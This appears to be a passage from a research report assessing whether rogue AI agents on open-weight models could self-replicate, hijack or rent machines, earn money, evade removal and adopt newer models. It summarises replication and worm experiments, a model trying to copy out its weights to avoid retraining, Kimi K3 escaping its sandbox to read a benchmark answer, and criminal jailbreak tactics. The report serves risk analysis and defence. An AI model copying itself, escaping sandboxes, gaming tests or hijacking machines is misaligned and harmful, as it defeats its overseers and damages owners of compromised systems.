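More recent forecasts suggest a longer wait. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release, and called this conservative. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with closed models from December 2025 to February 2026, so on Osman's forecast an agent with a gaming card would trail the closed frontier by roughly two years. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* makes a similar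 forecast for home computers costing $1,000 to $5,000, and adds 6 to 12 months for performance in real use to catch up with benchmark scores.

Osman's two years is a forecast, while Epoch's 6 to 12 months was measured before the 2026 models came out, so the two are hard to compare. Small models improved in 2026, which gives some support to shorter estimates. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than a model four times its size from the previous generation. For long unsupervised work, a year looks like a reasonable lower estimate, and two years is possible.

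Several of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards together offer a middle tier, at far less than the cost of a server of H200s. Helix tried to run GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that takes up 181 GiB, on this hardware. The model downloaded at 80 to 110 MiB a second, a speed at which even Kimi K3 would take only four to five hours to download. Running the model was harder because the standard software supported Nvidia's data centre processors but not the workstation cards. The first attempts failed before the model could answer anything.

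### Do larger models slow passive upgrading?

The parameter count of the largest open model grew more than fourfold in 19 months. DeepSeek V3 had 671 billion parameters in December 2024. Kimi K2 had a trillion in July 2025, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, thought it might be the largest open model yet. In July 2026, Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion, according to Tunguz (2026).

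Memory requirements grew more slowly than parameter counts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2, but its files are only about 1.6 times as large, because Moonshot published K2 at 8 bits per parameter and most of K3 at 4. Developers can't repeat that reduction many times, because errors grow quickly below 4 bits, as QuantTrio's measurements show. If models keep growing, their memory requirements will probably grow at nearly the same rate.

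A population of rogue agents that could not get bigger machines would miss the largest releases, but in 2026 one limited to servers with eight H200s would have waited only about a month for a comparable model. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July and did not fit on such a server unless heavily compressed. Z.ai promised to release the weights of GLM-5.3, which does fit, by the end of August. According to SemiAnalysis, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 the same score as K3, although it has about a quarter as many parameters. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for K3, so the population would have had good reason to prefer the smaller model for hacking anyway.

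GLM-5.3 also shows that models can improve without growing. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, which is further training to improve an existing model's skills or behaviour. GLM-5.2 scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench. An agent already running GLM-5.2 could switch to GLM-5.3 by downloading new files, without new hardware.

Agents on gaming cards can't run the largest releases at any level of compression. Fitting Kimi K3 into 32 GB would leave less than a tenth of a bit for each parameter. These agents may still benefit when developers distill the largest models into ones that a gaming card can run. Epoch's data include a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1-0528 and published on the same day as that model.

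## Whether models already released suffice

A rogue population can survive without new releases only if some published model is already capable enough to sustain it. The agents would have to copy themselves, obtain and pay for machines, repair faults and withstand people's attempts to remove them.

The agents could rent their machines or hijack them, and researchers have tested hijacking much more thoroughly than renting.

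### Early replication tests

In Pan and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself. Air and colleagues, who review this work, report that it produced a working copy in 70% of attempts with a simple harness. A mid-sized open model could therefore copy itself early on, as long as it didn't have to break into a computer first.

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published the same year, covered more of the problem. With ten attempts at each task, the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues scored each task separately, so their results don't show whether one agent could complete them all in a row. For example, a model that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time would finish all eight only 43%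 of the time.

### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues combined the steps in May 2026. In each run, an agent and its target were in two isolated containers on a GPU server. The target ran a web application with one planted weakness. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the agent to get into the target, find login details there and install a full copy of the model and its harness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The researchers did more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the prompt.

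The open models worked in pairs. One agent broke in and then started a second to do the copying, so that neither ran out of space in its context window. The percentages in the table exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Open model | Runs | Refusals | Took full control of target | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 64% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 36% | 0 of 25 |
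| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 81% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 58% | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The refusals are a minor obstacle, since they depended on how the prompt described the task.

The agents often failed after taking control of the target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control in 30 runs but started the copying agent in only 15 of them. Qwen3.6-27B got its weights onto the target 27 times and had the model running 16 times. Air and colleagues blame most failures at the copying stage on agents running out of context or file transfers timing out, and they had not tuned the harness for any of the open models. Tuning it could probably raise these rates without a better model.

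The researchers tested whether copies could make further copies by starting new runs from saved machines that an agent had set up. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. The later targets had different weaknesses, so the decline doesn't mean the copies were faulty. An agent with one try at each target would get through all three about once in 900 attempts, though a real agent could keep trying.

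The researchers also ran a chain across ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. They had arranged for the same target name to lead to the next machine each time, so no copy had to find its own target. They report only one such chain, which shows that this is possible but doesn't give a success rate.

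The closed models, which were installing Qwen's weights instead of their own, improved quickly from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of their combined runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of its runs.

GLM-5.2, an open model released a month after Palisade's paper, performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. If it is also as good at copying, it may already be much closer to 81% than to the 33% reached by the best open model that Air and colleagues tested. GLM-5.2 also succeeded in Anthropic's simplified replication test, but that test used a different design, so it can't confirm the figure.

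### A worm that shares stolen processors

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and computer owners can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. Guan and colleagues built one that uses an open model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They released it in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices, all with weaknesses common in real companies.

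The model was small enough to run on one GPU, and infected machines without a GPU could use the model on infected machines that had one. The worm could therefore target more machines than Palisade's agents could, and it had no central server that someone could switch off.

Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human help. On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and installed itself on 20.4, or 62%. (Guan and colleagues report the first percentage as 73.8%, but that is the ratio of 23.1 to the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified.) The longest line of descent ran to seven generations of copies, and the average was about five.

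In these runs, the worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. It did so by reading the published warnings. A rogue population could therefore keep exploiting newly discovered flaws without adopting a newer model.

The harness accounts for much of the success. Earlier researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak, and Guan and colleagues agree that these models repeat failed attempts, forget passwords they have found and write faulty code. Their harness splits the work into stages, records discoveries and gives the model technical guidance when it needs it. The researchers have kept most of the details private. A rogue agent would have to get an equally good harness from the person who launched it or write one itself.

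The paper is still a preprint under peer review, and no one was trying to find or stop the worm during the tests.

### From a test network to the internet

Whether a hijacking population grows depends on how many copies each agent makes before someone removes it. Call this number R. If an agent finds k suitable machines a day, makes a working copy on each with probability p, and lasts T days, then

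R = k × p × T

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. With T = 10 and Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, each agent would only have to find one suitable machine about every three days to keep R above 1. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, so copying speed would hardly limit growth.

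But the 33% success rate applies to easy targets. Each of Palisade's targets had a simple weakness, kept login details where the agent could reach them, and had no firewall or intrusion detection. If the success rate on real servers were one in a thousand, an agent would have to find 100 suitable machines a day. Nobody has measured, outside a laboratory, the success rate or how many suitable machines an agent can find in a day. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding vulnerable servers that have GPUs and are reachable from the internet. Their own agents didn't have to search for servers, because the prompt named the target.

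T could also be shorter than 10 days, the median for ordinary intrusions, because an agent that keeps a company's GPUs busy may be easier to notice.

Later models have been tested on harder targets than Palisade's, with mixed results. In tests that CAISI (2026) ran jointly with AISI, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company in one of ten attempts. The test did not penalize it for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, K3 never gained full code execution, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

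An older model may be better for hijacking than the newest release. According to Ding and Anderson, by November 2026 Moonshot had reduced the attack skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent had done the same with Hy4. A rogue population could still use the original K3 to break into machines and a newer model for other work.

### Acting without instructions

In both the Palisade and the worm experiments, researchers set the agents up to spread. A person who launches a population of agents on purpose can write the same instructions, so this limitation matters mainly for scenarios in which an agent goes rogue by itself.

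Models sometimes try to copy themselves without being told to, but usually in situations that researchers built to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after being fine-tuned on documents about its developer's plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests, tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

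An incident in August 2026 added some evidence about an open model, Kimi K3. The security company Frontier Security was testing K3's defensive skills in a sandbox, a test environment that blocked most of the internet. Paganini (2026) reports in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the configuration left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable by mistake. K3 checked its connections, found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the answer. It did not attack any outside system, unlike the American models in that summer's other incidents (The Next Web, *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox*, 2026).

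Frontier ran the K3 test independently, using software that AISI makes freely available (Insurance Journal, 2026). Several news reports instead said that K3 had escaped from AISI's sandbox. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called the claims inaccurate and irresponsible and said that users of the software configure the containment themselves.

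Frontier's chief, Yaron Singer, said that K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model". K3 did not break into anything, so the incident is poor evidence of hacking skill. It is better evidence of initiative, since K3 used a connection that nobody had told it to look for, as the quickest way to complete its task. The same initiative could help an agent whose task was to stay online, but no report of the incident describes K3 trying to copy itself or keep running after the test.

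During AISI's tests that summer, closed models tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The attempts failed because a human maintainer refused to approve the code.

### Earning an income

None of these agents had to earn money. Palisade's researchers paid for their four rented machines, and the worm's creators supplied the machines it used. An agent can do without money if it hijacks all its computing power, as the worm did, but an agent that rents machines needs money unless somebody else pays.

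The agents would need little money at first. Air and colleagues put the rent of a single A100, which can run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. If the agents sold small programming jobs for $50 each, they would need 15 to 30 paid jobs a month. If customers accepted only one job in ten, the agents would have to deliver 150 to 300 a month, or five to ten a day. Several agents can share one copy of the model, so they could probably produce that much work. Finding enough customers willing to tolerate a 90% failure rate would be harder.

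Evidence on whether open models do work that people would pay for is indirect and consists of benchmark results, such as Kimi K3's on long-running agent tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro's on financial research. A good score means that a model can produce a useful report or program. To support itself this way, an agent must also find a buyer, agree on a price, receive the money and spend it on computing power, often through companies that ask for identification. Fraud avoids some of these problems but adds others, and METR's estimate of the income from fraud depends on an assumed market share.

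A human sponsor could make income unnecessary for a long time. At Palisade's prices, renting one A100 for a year costs between about $8,800 and $17,500. A person could pay that in advance, or leave the agent some cryptocurrency as people do in Ånestrand's scenario, and then lose control of the agent. The population could hardly grow on that money, but one copy could wait for better models. The lack of evidence about income therefore casts more doubt on whether a population could grow by renting than on whether a few agents could survive.

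### Lasting for months

The worm's seven days are the longest period in any of these replication experiments, and a week is too short to show much about survival over months. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of failing for good, because its account closes, its software breaks or its owner finds it. It has a 93% chance of surviving a week but only a 16% chance of surviving six months. If the daily chance of failure is 0.1%, those chances rise to 99% and 84%. Researchers would have difficulty distinguishing these two agents with seven-day tests.

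Copies help because when one fails, the others can keep running, but they help less when they all share a weakness. If every copy runs the same harness, one software update can break them all. Copies will also inherit any mistake in the original's notes.

Some evidence suggests that open models can deal with faults as they arise. Palisade's agents chose for themselves how to move the weights and set up the software, and they used several methods. But they did this within a session of about an hour, with a clear test of success. An agent that runs for months would also have to notice problems that develop slowly, such as a disk filling up, falling income or a plan that stopped working weeks ago. Guan and colleagues found that small models tend to repeat failed approaches, which would be expensive for an agent that pays by the hour, although their harness kept the repetition under control for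 a week.

Agents that don't break down could still be removed, and none of the replication experiments included anyone trying to remove them. A defender who finds one copy can look for the same traces elsewhere, warn cloud companies and block the addresses the copies use. The agents would then have to change how they work faster than defenders can share what they have learned. Defenders would respond to a worm at once, but they may take a long time to pursue an agent that behaves well on a rented machine.

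### Which requirements published models meet

The table gives a judgement on each requirement for open models published by late 2026.

| Requirement | Best evidence from open models | What no test has included | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy itself | Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs and formed a chain across four machines | Copying the largest open models | Met, on a machine with a suitable GPU |
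| Hijack machines | The worm spread to 62% of a 33-machine network | Defended networks and a search for victims | Partly met |
| Rent machines and earn the money for them | Good scores on some business benchmarks | Real customers, payments and identity checks together | Unknown |
| Repair faults | Agents solved installation problems, and the worm ran for a week | Faults that build up over months | Partly met |
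| Survive removal | None | Anyone trying to remove the agents | Unknown |

Better harnesses could change these judgements without any new release. In Palisade's tests many failures came from the harness, and with the worm's harness, a model that earlier researchers would have considered too weak did a week of useful work. Air and colleagues also cite a finding by the security company AISLE that small open models with well-built harnesses can match the best closed models on some hacking tasks. A published model that can't support a rogue population today might be able to once somebody writes better software around it, and the weights will still be available then.

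## How quickly criminals adopt new open models

The nearest available evidence on how quickly a rogue AI population would adopt new models comes from criminals, who sometimes leave logs of which model they used and when. Several of the best-documented cases involve state-backed spies, who also use open models.

### Cases with dates

In July 2023, security researchers described WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that apparently ran on GPT-J, the model METR asked its agents to install that same year. GPT-J's developers had released it in June 2021, about 25 months earlier.

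A better-documented case is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned of on 10 July 2025 from reports of emails impersonating ministry officials. CERT-UA attributed it with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state group, according to The Hacker News (2025). According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, the malware used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write one-line Windows commands that collected documents and system information. Alibaba had published the model in November 2024, about eight months before CERT-UA learned of the malware.

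The shortest delay in a real attack is about two months. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found a hackers' server whose files anyone could read. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes logs from 8 to 12 June in which DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code served as the harness. The hackers broke into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two Taiwanese companies. DeepSeek had released V4-Pro in April, 39 to 68 days before the first log. The hackers may have started using it before that log, so the delay could be shorter.

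Hackers showed interest in GLM-5.2 even sooner. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and about a week later Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety training. The Axios article, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, doesn't connect the model to any attack.

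CrowdStrike, another security company, found the largest campaign. A Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda began using an attack harness called ARTEX on 17 October 2026 and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The harness ran mostly on DeepSeek, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), which doesn't name the version. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of the organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that hackers had compromised about 140, including some it inferred with moderate confidence.

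| Case | Open model | Weights published | First dated use or report | Delay | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | GPT-J | June 2021 | July 2023 | About 25 months | Unknown |
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | 10 July 2025 | About 8 months | A hosting service |
| Lone hacker in China | DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown | 7 May 2026 | Unknown | DeepSeek |
| Hackers found by Hunt.io | DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 39 to 68 days | Unknown |
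| Russian-language forums | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Late June 2026 | About a week, discussion only | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown | 17 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The table leaves out PromptLock because researchers at New York University wrote it as a prototype. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first ransomware to use AI. It ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was then three weeks old. That short delay shows how fast academics can adopt a new model, but it is little evidence of how fast criminals do.

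### Downloaded models and hosted ones

A rogue agent that upgrades passively downloads the weights and runs them itself. In the two cases where investigators could tell who was running the model, an outside company was running it for the hackers. LAMEHUG sent its requests to Hugging Face's hosting service. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the lone hacker to Zhuhai, China. That hacker used DeepSeek's own paid service.

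Kaspersky may have found an exception in a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security reports that the language model ran on the hackers' own control server but doesn't name the model. Its description could also mean that only the harness ran there.

Ding and Anderson write that hackers are attracted to open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. That is plausible, but a hacker who pays DeepSeek for access gets neither benefit. DeepSeek could have closed the Zhuhai hacker's account, just as OpenAI disabled one it believed belonged to the same campaign. He gained a low price and weak safeguards, which a closed model could also have offered.

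These delays therefore mostly measure how long hackers take to set up their tools to use a new service. An agent that paid a host to run the model could adopt it as fast as the hackers did, but one that ran the model on its own machine might take longer.

### Is the delay shrinking?

The three delays between a model's release and a criminal use with a known date fall from 25 months to eight and then to about two. There are several reasons to doubt this apparently strong trend.

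Long delays for recent models have not had time to appear. By the end of November 2026, V4-Pro had been public for at most eight months. If a criminal group adopts it in 2028, the delay will be about two years, but nobody can count that case yet. Any list of cases compiled in 2026 will therefore contain only short delays for models published that year, even if criminals are adopting models no faster than before.

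Developers now release a better open model about every two months, so a hacker starting a campaign has several recent ones to choose from. GPT-J was weak and had few practical uses for criminals when it came out, which could explain much of the 25 months they took to adopt it.

The dates also depend on when investigators detect the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that CERT-UA published its notice on 17 July 2025, a week after receiving the first reports. The Hunt.io case took about five weeks to become public. Its first logs are from 8 June, and Paganini (2026) covered it on 16 July in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. In both cases the hackers could have begun earlier. As more investigators look for AI in attacks, they will find it sooner, and measured delays will fall even if hackers' habits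 don't change.

Investigators also mostly see careless hackers. Hunt.io found an open server. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai hacker because his agent had started a file server in his home directory, which exposed his passwords for AI services, his target lists and the agent's logs. CrowdStrike studied four other groups that had all left their AI systems open to the web, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. More careful groups might adopt models faster, and investigators would be less likely to find them.

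The evidence shows that some hackers can start using a new open model within about two months, but not how long most of them take or whether that time is falling.

### Why many hackers stay with older models

The four groups CrowdStrike described were active between May and August 2026. They used both open and closed models, including several versions of DeepSeek and Claude, and almost always chose an older version over the most advanced one. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said they matched the model to the task to save money, as ordinary customers do.

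A more capable model would have added little to these attacks. Meyers said the groups exploited common security problems that the victims had left unfixed, and used no new techniques or previously unknown flaws. In one of Vapor Panda's attacks, the operator gave the agent a file taken from a Greek government mail server in 2022. The file contained keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agent used them to read officials' mailboxes.

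LAMEHUG fits the same pattern. By July 2025 DeepSeek had released R1-0528, then the best open model on Epoch's index, but the malware only needed short Windows commands, which the small Qwen model could write.

Price can also keep criminals from using the best open model. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, said in August 2026 that it had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3 and believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Chinese hackers preferred DeepSeek for its low cost and weak safeguards, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. K3's weights came out on 27 July, so TeamT5 had only a few weeks to see an attack.

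In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At Moonshot's prices for K3, reading that many would cost $420 if the model had read all of them before and $4,200 if they were all new, plus the cost of the text it wrote. A spy agency could easily pay that for an important target, but someone breaking into hundreds of organisations in the hope that a few will pay a ransom would want something cheaper.

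Some hackers try several models. The Zhuhai hacker set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models alongside DeepSeek, and also tested Western tools. His configuration listed GLM-5, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.1 a month before the session that Unit 42 recovered. He may not have updated the settings of a tool he hardly used. A hacker can have access to many models and still do nearly all the work with one.

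New harnesses seem to spread faster than new models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes three ARTEX campaigns that researchers made public in October 2026. Google's threat researchers had seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August. Its documentation suggests that it works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other providers. The developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report. A hacker may gain more from switching to a better harness than from switching to a better model.

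### Closed models on stolen accounts

Many criminals want closed models despite their stricter safeguards. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called Western models "highly sought-after" but said they take much more effort to jailbreak. No one has published a reliable count of criminals who prefer closed models to open ones, and each investigator sees only part of the market.

All four of the groups CrowdStrike described used Claude Code, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*. This doesn't prove they all preferred Claude, because Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did with V4-Pro in the Hunt.io case. One group did access Claude itself, through a Chinese proxy service. Hackers also told the models that their attacks were authorised security tests, and some put files in the agent's working folder to make this look true.

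Other criminals use stolen access to AI services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a trade in stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to an AI service. Thieves find the keys in phone apps, public code and hacked companies, then use them or sell them to resellers who offer cheap access. A lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

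A stolen API key gives the thief computing power at someone else's expense and makes the requests look as if they come from the real customer. A rogue agent could steal keys too, and would then have a closed model as soon as customers did, without waiting for open models to catch up or finding a server that could run one. The developer could end this access at any moment, so it isn't passive upgrading, but it could fill the months before a comparable open model appears.

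Criminals have had less success with the most capable models. A Russian-speaking hacker attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models. Its report covers only activity it detected on its own service, so criminals may have used those models unnoticed or moved to open models from other developers.

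### Where the comparison with rogue agents breaks down

Criminals who use a model in an attack also have bank accounts, contacts and identity documents, and they can buy what they can't build. According to NDTV, one Chinese startup with about ten employees sold hacking software to at least four groups for between $44,500 and $74,000. A rogue agent that adopted the same model would have to replace these resources by itself.

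Human skill also matters during the attack. The Zhuhai hacker's agent tried published exploits against two kinds of software, but the targets' settings blocked them. Working by hand, he stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. In CrowdStrike's study, an inexperienced hacker in Indonesia gave Claude Code more than 800 ready-made sets of instructions, but still occasionally had to push it to keep trying. Vapor Panda's operator also stepped in at decision points.

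Experts disagree about how much human help is still needed. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. Anthropic describes operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, though people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. A successful criminal campaign with a new open model is therefore weak evidence that the model could run the same campaign alone.

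Agents could in some ways switch models faster than criminals, who have to hear about a release and find time to try it. Baker told Axios that attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their desire to use it. That lack of skill would slow people more than an agent that can read the instructions itself. Criminals who use hosted models may also need a new jailbreak for each release, which an agent running a copy with the refusals removed would not need.

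Rogue agents could also share upgrades more easily than criminals can. Rival gangs have reasons to keep a useful setup private, but cooperating agents would not. Once one agent had a new model working, the others could copy its setup, so the fastest criminal cases are a better guide to the agents' adoption delay than typical cases are.

A rogue agent that pays for its computing power would have much the same reason as a criminal to keep using a cheap model that brings in enough money.

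An adoption delay of one to two months is a reasonable assumption for a population that actively looks for better models. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills, such a population would trail closed models by 5 to 9 months if it had ample hardware. If it took eight months to adopt each model, as in the LAMEHUG case, it would trail by 12 to 15 months.

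## Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

Rogue agents that trail closed models by 5 to 9 months are easier to contain only if defenders use those months to fix the weaknesses that new closed models can find.

### The preparation window

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can act before open models catch up and give anyone the same hacking skills without the same safeguards. By AISI's figures, this window lasts 4 to 7 months. It helps defenders most when the closed model's developer keeps attackers from using the model. If anyone can subscribe, criminals with stolen accounts can start using it as soon as defenders do.

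With Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare. It announced the model on 7 April 2026, withheld it from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, a programme for using it in defence (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months later, in August. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

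Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its test results suggest that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, which are working attacks on a particular software flaw. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind on Barry's broader index of hacking skills, so defenders seem to have had less time to prepare for exploit building than the average lag would suggest.

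### How long a fix takes

To use the lag, defenders have to find flaws, write fixes, ship them and get users to install them. AI models have sped up finding flaws the most. The other steps depend on software companies' schedules and their customers' habits.

People who find a serious software flaw usually report it privately and give the software company up to 90 days to ship a fix before going public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives times for the later steps.

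| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write and ship a fix after a private report | Customary limit | Up to 90 days |
| Ship a fix that is already in public source code | 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026 | Median of 19 days |
| Offer an update to 90% of a company's computers | Windows Autopatch, a managed update service | 7 days |
| Force those computers to restart | Windows Autopatch | 11 days |
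| Fix a flaw throughout a typical company | Companies in general | Many weeks or months |

Suppose a defender reports a flaw on the first day of a four-month window. The software company takes the full 90 days to release a fix, and a customer with Autopatch finishes installing it 11 days later. That customer is safe after 101 days, about three weeks before the window closes. If the defender had found the flaw a month later, the fix would have come too late. In a seven-month window, defenders could keep finding flaws for more than three months and still finish in time.

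Many customers are much slower to install updates. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched. Companies often have to test an update first in case it crashes something, and many updates require taking systems offline.

Xiao and colleagues write that factory control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets are especially hard to patch because they may have fixed maintenance dates or depend on the manufacturer for updates. An industry commentator in SecureWorld's *Alert* adds that owners of networked cameras and door controls often don't know what devices they have. Three extra months would do little to protect cameras that nobody updates. This matters for agents small enough to run on household devices, but agents that need powerful GPUs have to break into machines whose owners are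 more likely to maintain them.

### Published fixes as clues for attackers

Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was. Once the fix is public, users are exposed until they install it, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix came out. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

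The time attackers take to exploit a disclosed flaw has fallen sharply. Digital Today reports that attackers recently used one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another after less than 10. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview worked from a set of 18 Firefox fixes and produced its first working exploit within an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Those tests covered only Firefox's JavaScript engine, so the model didn't have to get past the browser's other protections.

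Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested an open model against the whole Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, which Epoch AI published on 29 October. Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release day, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave it no more help. The model counted as successful if opening a web page was enough to let the page read a file on the visitor's computer.

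GLM-5.3 did this against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, though the researchers had presented the work as a security exercise.

The six successes are not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on one further flaw that was not yet public. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. The $1,000 figure excludes most of the research budget of more than $100,000, some of which went on preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much again.

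Chrome may not be safe for long. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash two known Chrome flaws, and it turned them into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Its task was easier than GLM-5.3's in Epoch's study because it didn't have to choose the flaws.

Defenders no longer have months to prepare for this kind of attack, only the days between publishing a fix and installing it. If a fix takes a week to reach users and an attacker needs two days to prepare the attack, users are exposed for five days. A rogue population running GLM-5.3 could try this again with each new batch of fixes. It would still need to attract visitors to its page, which the study didn't test.

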